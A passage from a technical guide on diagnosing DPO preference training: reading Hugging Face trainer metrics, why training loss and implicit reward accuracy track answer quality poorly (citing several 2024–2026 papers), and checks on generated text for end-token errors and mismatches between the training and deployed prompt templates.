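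### Reading the training logs

The implicit rewards and the loss have the same initial values whichever tokens are counted, but the log-probabilities depend on those tokens. Hugging Face's trainer records the log-probabilities separately for the chosen and rejected responses. In the earlier example with an unmasked prompt, the chosen response's log-probability is −30 with the correct mask and −70 without it. Calculating the log-probabilities by hand for one short batch and comparing them with the recorded values tests both the mask and the one-position shift.

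The trainer also logs `mean_token_accuracy`, the share of unmasked tokens in the chosen response that match the model's most probable prediction. An instruction-tuned model should predict many tokens of an ordinary answer correctly, so a value near zero at the start of training suggests misaligned labels or the wrong tokenizer. A moderately low value may just mean that another model wrote the responses.

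At the first training step, reward accuracy should be 0% apart from rounding, rather than the 50% that random guessing would give. Every pair is a tie at that point, and Hugging Face's metric counts ties as wrong.

Pairs without any difference stay tied for the whole run, so they limit the loss as well as the accuracy. If they make up a fraction $q$ of the data, the average DPO loss can't fall below $0.693q$, which is 0.139 for $q = 0.2$. A logged loss of 0.40 would then mean an average of 0.33 on the pairs that do differ.

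A loss that stays near 0.693 can also come from a low learning rate or contradictory labels. To separate these causes, a script can score a sample of pairs after a few hundred steps and list those whose reward margin is still exactly zero. The margins of ordinary hard pairs will usually have moved slightly. Hugging Face's trainer accepts custom evaluation metrics, but not with the Liger Kernel, so users of that kernel need a separate script.

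Reward accuracy that rises very high early in training is also worth checking. Human annotators disagree about many answers, so 99% accuracy on held-out pairs after a few dozen steps suggests that the model is relying on an easier cue than answer quality. The cue may be a difference in format, or a real difference in style between two models that wrote the responses.

Swapping the labels can show whether the processing code causes a format difference between chosen and rejected responses. Before rendering, a script exchanges the two responses in a random half of the pairs, then trains a model briefly. The labels now contain no preference, so held-out accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so 60% would be strong evidence that the code treats the two columns differently. The test misses format differences already in the stored responses,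 because they move with the text during the swap. Counting the first differing tokens covers that case.

### How well the curves predict generated text

Even on correct data, DPO's training loss and implicit reward accuracy are poor predictors of the quality of a model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared implicit reward accuracy with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer. It found little to no correlation for DPO. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fit the pairs better and wrote better answers. Training loss was a similarly poor predictor of win rate.

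*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the gap. Reward accuracy measures whether training has moved the model toward the chosen response relative to the reference model, whereas ranking accuracy measures whether the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one. If training reduces this difference to 9, the pair counts as correct in reward accuracy, although the rejected response is still much more probable.

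Chen and colleagues prove how far the loss has to fall before the ranking is right. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$, the condition is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the loss on that pair must fall to 0.313, and with $c = 30$ to 0.049. In their experiments on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its minimum. (Their measure counts a tie as correct, so pairs that truncation has made identical would raise it, while they lower Hugging Face's.)

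They also measured win rates during DPO training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling. This result comes from one dataset and an older, small model, but it shows that answers can get worse even while the loss on held-out pairs is falling.

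Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. Stored pairs may contain responses the model would rarely write, so accuracy on them gives the wrong weight to each kind of answer. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

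*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found that a positive implicit reward on the chosen response was more informative for choosing checkpoints than the margin or the accuracy. A negative reward means that the model has become less likely than the reference model to give that response.

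That rule may not hold elsewhere. Hugging Face says DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely, and in many runs both rewards fall. A negative chosen reward is therefore a reason to look at generated answers, but it doesn't by itself indicate a data error.

### Tests on generated text

Two tests can run at every checkpoint without a judge. A script generates answers to about 200 held-out prompts, using the deployed settings and a generous token limit, and records each answer's length and whether it ended with a stop token. The script should also run the same prompts on the starting checkpoint for comparison.

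A fall in the share of answers that stop points to an EOS error, and the text after the proper end of an answer helps to identify it:

- A visible end marker suggests that the tokenizer split the marker into ordinary tokens, or that the model learned an end token the software doesn't recognise.
- An invented user message suggests a wrong stop token or training examples without a boundary between them.
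- A sentence that simply continues suggests missing or one-sided end tokens.

If the starting checkpoint has the same problem, preference training didn't cause it. Answers that stop mid-sentence suggest the code added an EOS token after truncation, or to samples that had reached their token limit.

Length comparisons should include only answers that ended before the token limit, because the limit determines the length of the others. An increase in length doesn't prove there is a data error, since DPO can learn to prefer longer answers from correct data.

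Judging quality takes more work. Matrenok and colleagues saved five checkpoints per run and scored newly generated answers three times, using one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and another to report the result. When they trained Llama with DPO on the Magpie-Air dataset, the checkpoint they selected came from step 160, about a fifth of the way through training.

Each evaluation of an agent that uses tools requires a full run of the task, so *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluated only four checkpoints. In three supervised runs, the evaluation loss was lowest near step 600, but two of the models had their best accuracy at step 1,396. For its DPO runs, the paper therefore saved checkpoints every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on development tasks.

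In the last test, the developer runs both the starting model and the trained model under the training template and the deployed one. The starting model provides a baseline, since one template may suit it better even before training. Suppose its win rate against a fixed opponent is 50% under either template, while the trained model reaches 62% under the training template and 53% under the deployed one. Training then produced a gain of 12 points under the training template, but users would get only 3. If the gap is that large, the developer should return to the comparison of prompt ids.

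The tau2-bench study gives an idea of how much a mismatch between training and deployment can hurt performance. An early version of its adapter, a small set of trained weights added to the model, was trained without the ToolGraph prompt that the deployed agent received. Using the adapter lowered the agent's average reward by 15%, from 0.349 to 0.296. That mismatch was in the prompt's content, so a wrong role marker or a missing line break could have a much smaller effect, or a larger one.
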